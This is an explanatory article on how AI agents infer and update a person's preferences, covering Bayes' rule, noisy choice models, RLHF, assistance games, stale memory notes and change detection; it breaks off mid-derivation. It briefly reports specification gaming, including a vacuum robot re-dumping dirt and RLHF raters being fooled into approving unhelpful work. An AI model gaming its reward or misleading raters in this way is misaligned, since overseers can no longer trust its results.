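# Stale beliefs and self-reinforcing error in agents that model a person's values

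## How an agent infers what someone wants

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a company, a robot or a computer program. When an agent acts on someone else's behalf, economists call that person its principal, a term that artificial intelligence researchers have adopted. A human travel agent and a program that books flights both have principals, and both need some way to predict what their principals want. An agent's way of predicting this is its model of the principal, which can be a probability distribution, a written profile or the internal states of a neural network.

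In economics, the difficulty of getting an agent to do what a principal wants is mostly one of motive. Employees have their own goals, so an employer has to design pay that makes them pursue the firm's profit. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that for a machine the difficulty is one of information, because the principal knows what they want and the agent does not. Writing the wishes down does not reliably solve this, since an agent can satisfy a written wish in a way the person did not want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. A vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

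People also leave most of their wishes unsaid, because they are busy getting something done. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, give the example of a customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight". The request identifies which flight to book today, but not whether the customer likes that airline, likes expensive flights, or would have taken a cheaper one had the airline offered it. The wording gives a little more evidence, since the customer could have said "the expensive flight" instead. Lin and colleagues paired up crowdworkers, gave one member of each pair a hidden set of flight preferences, and collected 2,568 messages to the partner who did the booking. Many messages, such as "one stop that is short", both requested a flight and described a preference. A program that treated the messages as evidence of both was 12% more accurate, in relative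 terms, than programs that treated them only as requests.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved that if people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, an agent that infers those preferences from the orders and acts on its best estimate does better on average than one that follows every order literally. The proof assumes that the agent's model of the person is sound. If the model omits something the person cares about, literal obedience can do better. Developers of current assistants also aim for more than obedience. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, distinguish helpfulness from "naive instruction-following". They give a deployed assistant several principals, including Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model and the end users, whereas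 most research on inferring preferences deals with one person at a time, usually the user.

### Bayes' rule and the hypothesis space

Bayes' rule states how an agent should revise its beliefs when evidence comes in. The agent starts with a hypothesis space, the set of possible preferences that it considers at all, and gives each hypothesis a probability. These starting probabilities are the prior. When the principal makes a choice, the agent works out how probable that choice would have been under each hypothesis, multiplies by the prior, and rescales so that the results add up to one. The new probabilities are the posterior. For a hypothesis h and a choice c:

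P(h | c) = P(c | h) × P(h) ÷ [the sum of P(c | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′]

The posterior then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*), so the agent never has to go back over old choices.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a flight-booking task small enough for a computer to apply Bayes' rule exactly. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. For each feature, a simulated user has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. Five options for each of four features give 624 possible users, excluding the one with no preferences at all, and the program starts by treating them all as equally likely. In each round it recommends one of three flights and then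 learns which one the user wanted. It picks the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. No system with the same information can do better on average, so the remaining 19% of errors reflect what five choices leave uncertain about the user's preferences.

Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so if an agent's hypothesis space leaves out the principal's actual preference, nothing the principal does will lead the agent to infer it. Researchers call such a model misspecified.

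### The noisy choice model

To use the rule, the agent needs P(c | h), the probability that a person with preference h would make choice c. It could assume that people always take the best option available, but then a single slip would eliminate the true hypothesis for good. Most work assumes instead that people choose well on the whole and make mistakes. In the standard version, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out in general form, the probability of an option rises exponentially with its value to the person:

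P(c | h) = exp(β × value of c under h) ÷ [the sum of exp(β × value of c′ under h) over every option c′]

The reliability parameter β, which many papers call the rationality parameter, is how closely the agent expects the principal's choices to follow the principal's preferences. When β is zero, the choices are random, and as β grows toward infinity, the probability that the principal picks the best option approaches 1. (Milli and colleagues divide by β where others multiply, so in their work a higher β means more random choices.) With two options, the odds of picking the better one are exp(β × the gap in value), so the principal in this model makes more mistakes when the options are close in value than when the gap is large.

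The formula is popular largely because it is practical, but other models are also reasonable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models, common in marketing research, in which a person's valuations fluctuate and the person picks whatever seems best at that moment. The same paper argues that inferring people's values accurately will require richer accounts of how people make decisions with limited mental resources.

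### A travel assistant with two hypotheses

For example, a travel assistant might consider only two hypotheses, that its principal prefers cheap trips or that they prefer fast ones. For each journey, the principal chooses between a cheap, slow trip and a fast, expensive one. The assistant expects the principal to follow their preference 80% of the time, whichever it is. Those are odds of 4 to 1, so the reliability parameter β times the gap in value between the trips must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. The assistant starts out treating the two hypotheses as equally likely.

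The principal books the cheap trip. Someone who prefers cheap trips would do this with probability 0.8, and someone who prefers fast trips with probability 0.2. The agent initially considered the two preferences equally likely, so it now puts the probability that the principal prefers cheap trips at (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 80%. Each further cheap choice multiplies the odds of that preference by four.

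| Cheap choices in a row | Odds of "cheap" against "fast" | Belief in "cheap" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 4 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

A fast choice divides the odds by four. The odds depend only on how many more cheap choices than fast ones the assistant has seen, not on their order. After five cheap choices, the assistant would have to see five fast ones to return to its starting odds.

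The same behavior by the principal strengthens the belief faster if the assistant expects people to follow their preferences more often. If it expected them to do so 60% of the time instead of 80%, each cheap choice would multiply the odds by 1.5, and five would bring the belief to about 88%. At 95%, each cheap choice would multiply the odds by 19, and three would bring the belief above 99.9%.

Setting the person's assumed reliability too low is safer than setting it too high. In simulations, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating reliability made the inference badly inaccurate, while underestimating it did less harm. The travel example shows why. Suppose a principal who prefers cheap trips books a fast one by mistake. If the agent assumes 80% reliability, the mistake divides the odds of the true hypothesis by 4, compared with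 99 if it assumes 99%.

Using a single fixed β also treats every mistake as random noise, but many mistakes are systematic. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who sees asthma on a patient's chart and then underweights signs of heart failure. More data of that kind would only make an agent more confident in the wrong conclusion. The paper's method sets β separately for each judgment. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias produced the judgment, and β falls toward zero as that estimate rises, so suspect judgments have little effect on the result. On training data in which the biased answer was preferred three times out of four, a model trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than one trained in the usual way. The method needs a judge that can recognize the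 bias, though a rough one was good enough here.

### Learning from behavior, comparisons and joint work

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and searches for behavior that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for doing this and described the full set of reward functions that would make a given way of behaving optimal. That set is always large, and it always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behavior optimal. Later Bayesian versions handle this ambiguity by placing a prior over the candidate reward functions.

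An agent can infer preferences from almost any behavior. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on, and a row of shoes by the door as evidence that someone chose to line them up. To interpret such evidence, the agent has to know what else the person could have done. It often has to guess, and a wrong guess about the alternatives leads to a wrong inference about the preference.

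People can judge some things they can't demonstrate, such as how to move a robot with many joints. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They trained a neural network to assign rewards that would predict the answers. The formula relating rewards to answers is the noisy choice model with two options. It works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. About an hour of such feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

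Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some errors no matter how obvious the better clip is. Every answer therefore has a probability between 5% and 95%, so a single comparison can shift the odds between two hypotheses by at most a factor of 19.

Learning from comparisons became a standard step in training language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) object in *AssistanceZero* that it gives a model no incentive to stay uncertain about what a user wants. Training rewards single replies that raters like, and raters may not like a clarifying question or a hedged answer. They can also be fooled into approving unhelpful work.

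Their alternative is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In an assistance game a person and an agent act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences. Only the person knows what those are. The agent thus gains by learning them and the person gains by teaching, without anyone having to program either aim. (The agent doesn't adopt the preferences as its own: on seeing someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring coffee, not to want some.)

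Teaching can mean acting differently from how one would act alone. In one example, a person can make two items in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person who values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48 would make two paperclips if acting alone. A robot that started with every weighting equally likely, and treated this choice as an expert's best effort, would estimate the value of a paperclip at 0.75 on average. It would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, those two items are worth 0.04 less to them than two paperclips, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50.

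Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the agent can act optimally using the state of the world and its current posterior, with no other record of the past. Any fault in the posterior therefore directly affects the agent's actions.

For years researchers could solve assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant to work out which of more than 10^400 possible houses its partner wants to build. With its help, a simulated partner needed 158 building actions instead of 200. The assistant also responded to corrections. When a human player broke one block of a wall that the assistant had built too high, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

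### What a language model assistant has instead

An assistant built on a large language model seldom keeps an explicit table of hypotheses. Its most immediate source of information about the user is the conversation history, which the model processes afresh before each reply. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns that history into something close to a Bayesian posterior. A language model writes out several guesses at the user's intent in ordinary sentences and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The method uses these scores as weights instead of the probabilities the model assigns to the text itself, because those probabilities often shift with typos and length, which have nothing to do with what the user wants.

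An agent carries information about a user from one conversation to the next in stored notes. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes two kinds of memory in ChatGPT: details the user has asked it to keep, such as a diet, and information from past chats, such as a remark about liking Thai food. Since April 2025, a background process has also curated memories from the chat history. Unlike a posterior, a note such as "prefers cheap trips" has no probability attached, and it looks the same after one cheap booking as after five. OpenAI writes that saved memories "tend to go stale over time".

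A network's internal states can also contain a model of the principal. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, studied a language model that Qiu and colleagues had trained to imitate the exact Bayesian program on the flight task. They could approximately recover the probabilities that Bayes' rule prescribes for the user's preferences from the activity of the model's middle layers. When they inserted a different prior into those layers, the recommendations shifted part of the way toward it. They found almost no trace of such beliefs in the same model before this training, so other assistants may not have a usable internal model of their users.

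The travel assistant that is 99.9% sure its principal prefers cheap bookings has made no error so far, but its calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the principal's preference is fixed, which is also part of the formal definition of an assistance game. A principal who changes jobs, however, may start to care more about speed than price. The second is that every booking is fresh evidence. Once the assistant is sure of the preference, it may come to offer little besides cheap options, and then a cheap booking reveals hardly anything about what the principal wants. This raises the questions of how an agent can notice that its model no longer fits and whether its own behavior can keep a wrong model in place.

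## Outdated, mistaken and incomplete models of a person's wishes

After five cheap bookings in a row, the travel assistant is 99.9% sure that its principal prefers cheap trips. The principal then books a fast, expensive one. The assistant divides the odds by four, which lowers its confidence only to 99.6%, so in effect it treats the booking as a slip. The booking may be a slip, but there are at least four other explanations.

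The principal may have changed, perhaps because a new job leaves them less free time. The assistant's belief is then stale, meaning it was correct when formed but no longer is. Or the preference may be the same and only the circumstances differ, for example because an employer is paying for this trip.

The assistant may also have been wrong from the start. Under its own assumptions this is very unlikely, because a principal who prefers fast trips would have had to slip five times in a row, which has a 1 in 3,125 chance of happening. It is much more likely if one of those assumptions is false. For example, if the fast trains were sold out on all five earlier dates, the cheap bookings are no evidence of what the principal prefers.

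Finally, the principal may care about something outside the hypothesis space, such as arriving before dark. The five cheap trips all arrived in daylight, but this time only the fast one did. The model is then misspecified because neither "prefers cheap" nor "prefers fast" is correct.

| Explanation | What the assistant should change | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The preference changed | Its belief about the preference from now on, but not about the past | Fast bookings continue even when the principal pays |
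| Only the circumstances changed | Its belief about who is paying | Cheap bookings return when the principal pays again |
| The assistant was wrong from the start | The belief and everything it inferred from it | Records show that the fast trips were sold out on the earlier dates |
| The right hypothesis is missing | The hypothesis space | Choices follow the arrival time, whatever the price or speed |
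| The principal slipped | Nothing | The principal cancels the booking |

The cause of a change in preference can matter too. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes users who change their minds because of new evidence from users whose opinions drift because a language model keeps nudging them.

### Why one choice cannot settle the matter

Under Bayes' rule, a choice that two explanations made equally probable leaves their odds against each other exactly where they were.

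Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 1% chance that the principal switched from preferring cheap trips to preferring fast ones just after the fifth booking, a 0.1% chance that they preferred fast trips all along, and a 98.9% chance that they have always preferred cheap ones. As before, it expects the principal to follow their preference 80% of the time.

| Fast bookings in a row | Still prefers cheap | Switched to fast | Always preferred fast |
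|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 95.7% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 13.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 58.4% | 37.8% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 26.0% | 67.3% | 6.7% |

A slip is still by far the best explanation after one fast booking, but by the fourth, the best explanation is a switch. However many fast bookings follow, a switch remains ten times as probable as a lifelong preference for fast trips, because both predict those bookings equally well. To tell these two explanations apart, the assistant needs evidence about the past, such as whether fast trips were available on the earlier dates.

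A change of circumstances causes the same difficulty. If the employer starts paying for every trip, a principal who still prefers cheap trips may book fast ones indefinitely. To learn that the preference remains, the assistant would have to see a trip that the principal pays for, or ask. The table also has no column for a wish to arrive before dark, so no series of bookings could make this assistant consider it.

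### Hard cases

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants notice that remembered facts about a user no longer hold. It gives the example of a user who enjoys cycling to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, the user mentions having broken a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The assistant should stop suggesting cycling routes for now, but it shouldn't conclude that the user has stopped liking bicycles. "Commutes by bike" is out of date, while "enjoys cycling" is probably still true, so an assistant that stored both as a single note would get one of them wrong. If the user didn't start cycling again once the leg had healed, that would be evidence that the preference had changed too.

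The line between preferences and circumstances also depends on how the model describes preferences. Suppose a fast train costs $60 more and saves two hours. A traveler who values an hour at $20 takes the slow train, and one who values an hour at $40 takes the fast one. If a raise moves someone from $20 to $40, an assistant that stores "prefers cheap trips" has to record a changed preference, while one that stores "values an hour of free time at an hour's pay" only has to record a new salary. In an extreme version of this second approach, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) modeled tastes as stable and attributed apparent changes in taste to accumulated experience with a good, as Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) recount in *HorizonBench*, another benchmark for assistants. Attributing changes to circumstances helps an agent only if it can observe those circumstances.

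The dieter who orders dessert is a harder case. The diet may have ended last week, or today may be the dieter's birthday. The diet may only ever have applied to weekdays, which the assistant never considered. Or the dieter may have given in to temptation. In the travel example, repetition gradually ruled out a slip because the model treats slips as independent, so four in a row have a chance of only 1 in 625. But lapses caused by temptation aren't independent, since someone who can't resist dessert on Monday probably can't on Tuesday either. Ten desserts are therefore compatible with a sincere wish to lose weight, but an assistant using the noisy choice model would take them as strong evidence of a preference for dessert.

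The agent would get better evidence from what the dieter orders when choosing a day ahead, or from whether they regret the dessert the next morning. Even then, people can disagree about whether the plan or the dessert order reflects what the dieter really wants. More observations won't resolve that, so either the agent's designers have to decide which one counts or the agent has to ask the dieter.

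Suppose someone says they care about the climate but flies every month. An assistant might consider only two hypotheses, that the person cares or that they don't, and treat the statement as 9-to-1 evidence that they care and each flight as 1.5-to-1 evidence that they don't. After five flights it would still lean slightly towards believing the statement, and after a sixth it would lean the other way. This is a poor inference for two reasons. All six flights may have a single cause, such as a partner who lives abroad, in which case they are hardly more informative than one. The person may also care about the climate but care more about seeing their partner, a possibility that neither hypothesis covers. The person's choice when a night train is almost as convenient would be more informative.

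### Revising a belief and updating it

Logicians distinguish correcting a mistaken belief from updating one that has become outdated. In the 1980s Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out postulates for belief revision, rules that a rational agent should follow when it adopts new information. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, trace the theory to the philosophy of science, where it is reasonable to assume a static world because the laws of physics don't change while a scientist is experimenting. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1991) objected that many changes to a database record changes in the world. If an employer raises Joe's salary by 5%, the old figure was correct until the raise. Katsuno and Mendelzon called this kind of change an update and proposed separate postulates for it.

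The two operations can produce different results from the same information. The survey *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) illustrates this with a basket that contains either an apple or a banana. The agent doesn't know which, so it considers two possible situations.

Suppose nobody has touched the basket, and the agent learns that it doesn't contain a banana. The agent should revise its beliefs by ruling out the situation with a banana and concluding that the basket contains an apple.

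Suppose instead that someone has taken the banana out, if there was one. The agent should then update its beliefs by changing each possible situation as little as it can to account for the removal. If the basket held an apple, it still does, and if it held a banana, it is now empty. The agent should therefore believe that the basket either contains an apple or is empty.

Suppose an assistant knows that its principal likes either window seats or aisle seats, but not which. If the principal says they have never liked window seats, the assistant can book the aisle. If a turbulent flight has put the principal off window seats, the assistant should ask, because the principal may have liked the aisle all along or may now have no favorite seat.

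In both examples, the new fact doesn't contradict anything the agent believed. The revision postulates therefore require the agent to keep all of its old beliefs and add the new one, so it still believes that "there is one piece of fruit in the basket". An update can remove that belief. The two theories agree in most other respects. Bonanno (2024) points out in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* that six of the eight revision postulates also hold for update, and the other two are stronger versions of update postulates.

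An agent that can only update cannot learn from a test. In *Generalized Update*, Boutilier (1995) gives the example of a beaker that holds either an acid or a base. The agent dips litmus paper into it and the paper turns blue, which indicates a base. Under Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules, the agent has to carry each earlier possibility forward separately, so it must still allow that the beaker held an acid and something extraordinary happened, such as someone switching the contents. Asking a principal a question is the same kind of test, since it changes the conversation to reveal something that was already true.

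Boutilier's alternative allows one observation to do both jobs. In his example, a warehouse agent believes a forecast of snow on Route 1 and expects its trucks to be late. One arrives on time. Either the truck sped through the snow, or it didn't snow. An explanation in this method consists of a starting situation, an event and an outcome, and in terms of probability its weight is:

P(explanation) = P(starting situation) × P(event | starting situation) × P(outcome | starting situation and event)

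The agent adopts the most plausible explanations and believes whatever follows from them. If it decides that there was no snow, it should also expect the other trucks on time, but not if it decides that one driver was unusually fast. For the travel assistant, the starting situation is the principal's original preference and the event is anything that might have changed it. The assistant can therefore use a single calculation to compare the possibility that its belief is stale with the possibility that it was always wrong.

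Without such a calculation, an agent will keep making the same kind of error. Friedman and Halpern showed that update, in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense, always explains a surprise by a recent change. An assistant that only updated would conclude from every booking that contradicted its model that its principal had just changed, and never that it had misunderstood them for a year. An assistant that only revised would make the opposite error and take a new preference as proof that the old one had never existed.

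Friedman and Halpern also argued that the usual contrast between belief revision for a static world and belief update for a changing one is somewhat misleading, because revision only requires that a proposition's truth value stay fixed. "The principal prefers cheap trips" can be true now and false later. Adding a date, as in "The principal preferred cheap trips in March", fixes the truth value, although the belief may turn out to have been mistaken. Dating beliefs therefore removes much of the difference between the two theories. If an assistant keeps written notes, dating each one would at least let it consider separately whether the note was ever correct and whether it still applies.

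Sometimes the evidence doesn't show whether a belief has become outdated or was always mistaken. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* describes an agent that believes a bird has a broken wing and then has to give up that belief. Either the wing has healed, which calls for an update, or it was never broken, which calls for a revision. The paper concludes that a strict distinction between the two isn't always possible.

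### When nobody announces the change

People seldom tell an assistant that one of its beliefs has expired. The user with the broken leg wanted medical advice and never mentioned commuting. Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict and define it formally. They describe a user by a set of attributes, such as health, location or way of commuting, each with a current value that the assistant can't observe directly. Let mₒ be an old message that supports the value vₒ(a) for an attribute a, let mₙ be a new message, and let K be general knowledge about the world. An implicit conflict exists if two conditions hold:

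1. Given K, the new message implies that the old value no longer holds: mₙ ⊨ ¬vₒ(a).
2. No message after mₒ, including mₙ itself, explicitly denies the old value, corrects it or marks it as out of date.

In a same-attribute conflict, which Chao and colleagues call Type I or co-referential, both messages are about the same attribute. For example, a user tells the assistant that their home is in Seattle and later brings up arranging utilities at a new Portland apartment. The two messages conflict about where the user lives, but the user never mentions having left Seattle.

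In a propagated conflict, or Type II, the new message changes one attribute in a way that makes a belief about another untenable. The broken leg is an example, because a change in health invalidates a belief about commuting. In another example, a user who has grown used to the pace of life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot, where it had come to escape relentless dry heat outdoors. To notice the conflict, an assistant has to know that Portland doesn't have that climate or those scorpions.

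The first condition requires stronger evidence than an assistant usually has. A user who sets up utilities in Portland may be helping a daughter move, and one who finds a scorpion may be on vacation. The assistant can only estimate how likely it is that the old value has expired, and it should sometimes ask. The definition also assumes that the old belief was once true, but the same two messages could instead show that the assistant misread the first one.

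Each case in the benchmark contains one abrupt change. Chao and colleagues list repeated changes and gradual drift among its omissions. A person whose taste fades over a year may never send a message that conflicts with the old belief.

### How often preferences change

How readily an agent should suspect that a person's preferences have changed depends on how often preferences change. To measure this, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks, about two weeks apart. In each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as liking spicy food, and others concerned values, such as making personal sacrifices to help others. Participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, then picked and rated six of their preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether the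 event had happened and rated the same six again. The study collected 83,024 ratings.

Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were underway and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this standard (95% confidence interval: 13.2% to 21.9%). On average, the ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points.

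The result depends heavily on the choice of three points:

| Minimum move | Share of events in which two to five ratings moved that far | Average number of ratings that moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 |

Li and colleagues set the threshold at three points to capture large changes. This is demanding on a seven-point scale, since someone who starts at the midpoint can meet it only by moving to either end. The count also leaves out events after which only one rating, or all six, moved that far. But the participants had picked preferences they expected the event to affect, so randomly selected preferences would probably have moved less.

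Noise could inflate the figure, because people don't always give the same rating twice, even when nothing about them has changed. If each rating had an independent 5% chance of moving by three points or more for reasons unrelated to the event, two to five of the six would do so after about 3% of events. At 13%, noise alone would produce the whole 17.5%. The estimate isn't adjusted for this. Li and colleagues excluded events that participants had delayed or canceled, but those events would make a useful comparison. If ratings moved nearly as often when the event hadn't happened, most of the apparent change would be noise.

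A two-week gap is also too short to show whether a change lasts. Someone who has just run a first marathon may rate exercise low because they are still sore, which is closer to the broken leg than to a new preference. Participants had planned the events, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of an unexpected illness or layoff. Nearly all the participants were under 40, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, so they were not typical of the public.

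Even so, the study gives an agent a better starting point than a guess. If 17.5% of events changed an average of 2.61 of the six ratings, an event had about a 7.6% chance of changing any particular rating. Suppose the travel assistant learns that its principal has started a new job, and uses 7.6% instead of the 1% chance of a switch assumed earlier. A changed preference then becomes the most probable explanation after two fast bookings instead of four, or after three if half of the measured change was noise.

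## Detecting that a person's preferences have changed

In the earlier calculations, the travel assistant's principal could switch preferences at only one point, just after the fifth booking. A real principal could switch before any trip. An assistant that ignores this possibility becomes harder to correct the longer it has been right about the principal's preferences.

### Why a long record slows correction

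If the assistant assumes that the preference never changes, 20 cheap choices raise the odds of "prefers cheap" to 4²⁰ to 1, or about 1.1 trillion to 1. It would take 20 fast choices in a row to bring the odds back to even. But a principal who now prefers fast trips still books a cheap one 20% of the time, so the lead of cheap choices shrinks by an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per trip, and the assistant would need about 33 trips to return to even odds.

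*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes the same problem in neural contextual bandits, programs that repeatedly choose an item for a user and train a neural network on the user's ratings. These programs track how much data they have about each kind of item, and their uncertainty can only shrink. Among users whose preferences had shifted, the predictions were worst for those who cared most about helpfulness, factuality and fluency, the qualities the program had learned best. This pattern persisted as training continued.

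Bayes' rule can handle change if the agent's model includes it. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 5% chance before each trip that the preference has flipped. If its belief in "cheap" after the last trip was p, its belief just before the next one is:

q = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p

It then applies Bayes' rule to the booking as before:

- After a cheap choice: new p = 0.8q ÷ [0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)]
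- After a fast choice: new p = 0.2q ÷ [0.2q + 0.8(1 − q)]

q can never exceed 95%, however sure the assistant was, so the assistant's confidence, p, has a ceiling. The ceiling is the value of p that another cheap choice would leave unchanged. It is the positive solution of 2.7p² − 2.45p − 0.2 = 0, which is p = 0.983. The assistant reaches 98.2% after five cheap choices, and two hundred more would raise it only to 98.3%.

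Now the principal books a fast trip. Just before the booking, q is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.983, or about 0.935. The booking lowers the belief to 0.187 ÷ (0.187 + 0.052), or 78%. Before the next trip q is 0.753, and a second fast booking lowers the belief to 0.151 ÷ (0.151 + 0.198), or 43%. Two fast choices are thus enough for the assistant to think the principal more likely prefers fast trips, whether it has previously seen ten cheap choices or a thousand.

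The result depends on the assumed chance of a change:

| Chance of a change before each trip | Highest belief in "cheap" | After one fast choice | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | 94.9% | 79.6% | 48.5% |
| 5% | 98.3% | 78.1% | 43.2% | 16.4% |
| 20% | 92.5% | 43.5% | 17.6% | 9.9% |

The faster the assistant corrects its belief, the more a slip misleads it. At 5%, a single slip lowers the belief by 20 percentage points, and recovering takes about three cheap bookings. At 20%, every slip makes the assistant think the principal prefers fast trips, and this principal slips on one trip in five.

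### Surprise

An agent can also look for change by checking how well it predicts what it observes. The usual measure of surprise, called Shannon surprise, is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what it then observed. In base 2, an event with probability one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with probability one quarter carries 2 bits.

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions of surprise. It gives the example of someone who expects a warm morning and opens the curtains to find snow. The snow might be surprising because the prediction was wrong, or because the person now has to trust the weather forecast less. Bayesian surprise measures something close to the second. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) defines it as the size of the change in belief that an observation causes, using a standard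 measure of the distance between two probability distributions.

Shannon surprise and Bayesian surprise can move in opposite directions. If the principal books a fast trip, the Shannon surprise for the assistant that assumes a fixed preference is 1.64 bits after one cheap trip and 2.32 bits after five, because the assistant has become surer that the next trip will be cheap. The Bayesian surprise is about 120 times smaller after five cheap trips than after one, because the booking hardly changes the belief. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) calls this tendency "increasing posterior stubbornness". It makes Bayesian surprise a poor way to detect stale beliefs, since it is smallest when the belief is most entrenched.

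Shannon surprise can be high even when the person's preferences haven't changed. If a traveler picks at random among 100 similar hotels, every booking carries about 6.6 bits of surprise, however well the agent understands the traveler. To tell whether an improbable choice is evidence of change, the agent has to estimate how probable that choice would be if the preference had changed.

### Comparing "changed" with "unchanged"

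A Bayes factor is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, compare the hypothesis that a change has just happened with the hypothesis that it hasn't:

S = P(observation | starting belief) ÷ P(observation | current belief)

The starting belief is in the numerator because, in the model, a change replaces the old preference with a new one drawn from that starting belief. With two equally likely preferences, half of these draws give the same preference as before, so a 5% chance of a switch corresponds to a 10% chance of a new draw.

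Suppose the travel assistant is at its ceiling of 98.3%. A fast booking has a probability of 50% under the starting belief and 21% under the current one, so S is about 2.4. For a cheap booking, S is 0.63, which is mild evidence against a change.

Liakoni and colleagues proved that exact Bayesian updating in this model is a weighted average of two simpler responses. One response adds the new observation to everything the agent already believed. The other discards the past and starts again from the prior and the new observation alone. If c is the chance of a new draw and m = c ÷ (1 − c), the weight on starting again is:

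weight = mS ÷ (1 + mS)

In the example, m is 1/9, so the weight on starting again is 0.21. Updating the old belief with the fast booking would give 93.5%, and starting again would give 20%. The weighted average is 0.79 × 93.5% + 0.21 × 20%, or 78%, which matches the earlier result. Forgetting is therefore part of correct inference when preferences can change, and the right amount depends on how surprising the observation is and how common changes are.

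### The cumulative sum test

A single booking seldom shows whether a preference has changed, so an agent needs to accumulate evidence. One of the earliest monitoring methods, the Shewhart chart used in factory quality control, evaluates each observation on its own. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) points out that this discards information. In the travel example, such a chart would have to either raise an alarm at every fast booking, causing a false alarm every five trips on average, or never raise one.

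In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which uses past observations too. The travel assistant can run it by keeping a count that starts at zero. It adds one for each fast choice and subtracts one for each cheap choice, but never lets the count go below zero. When the count reaches a chosen threshold, the assistant concludes that the preference has changed.

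These steps of one come from Bayes factors. If the principal has switched, a fast booking is four times as probable as otherwise, and a cheap booking is a quarter as probable. The count is the base-4 logarithm of the product of these factors. The floor at zero prevents a long run of cheap trips from delaying the detection of a later switch. Without it, 20 cheap trips would take the count to −20. The floor keeps the count at zero, so three fast bookings in a row are enough to reach three.

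To work out how often an alarm at three would be false, let T₀, T₁ and T₂ be the average number of further trips until an alarm when the count is at zero, one and two. While the principal still prefers cheap trips, the count rises with probability 0.2 and falls, or stays at zero, with probability 0.8:

- T₀ = 1 + 0.2T₁ + 0.8T₀
- T₁ = 1 + 0.2T₂ + 0.8T₀
- T₂ = 1 + 0.8T₁

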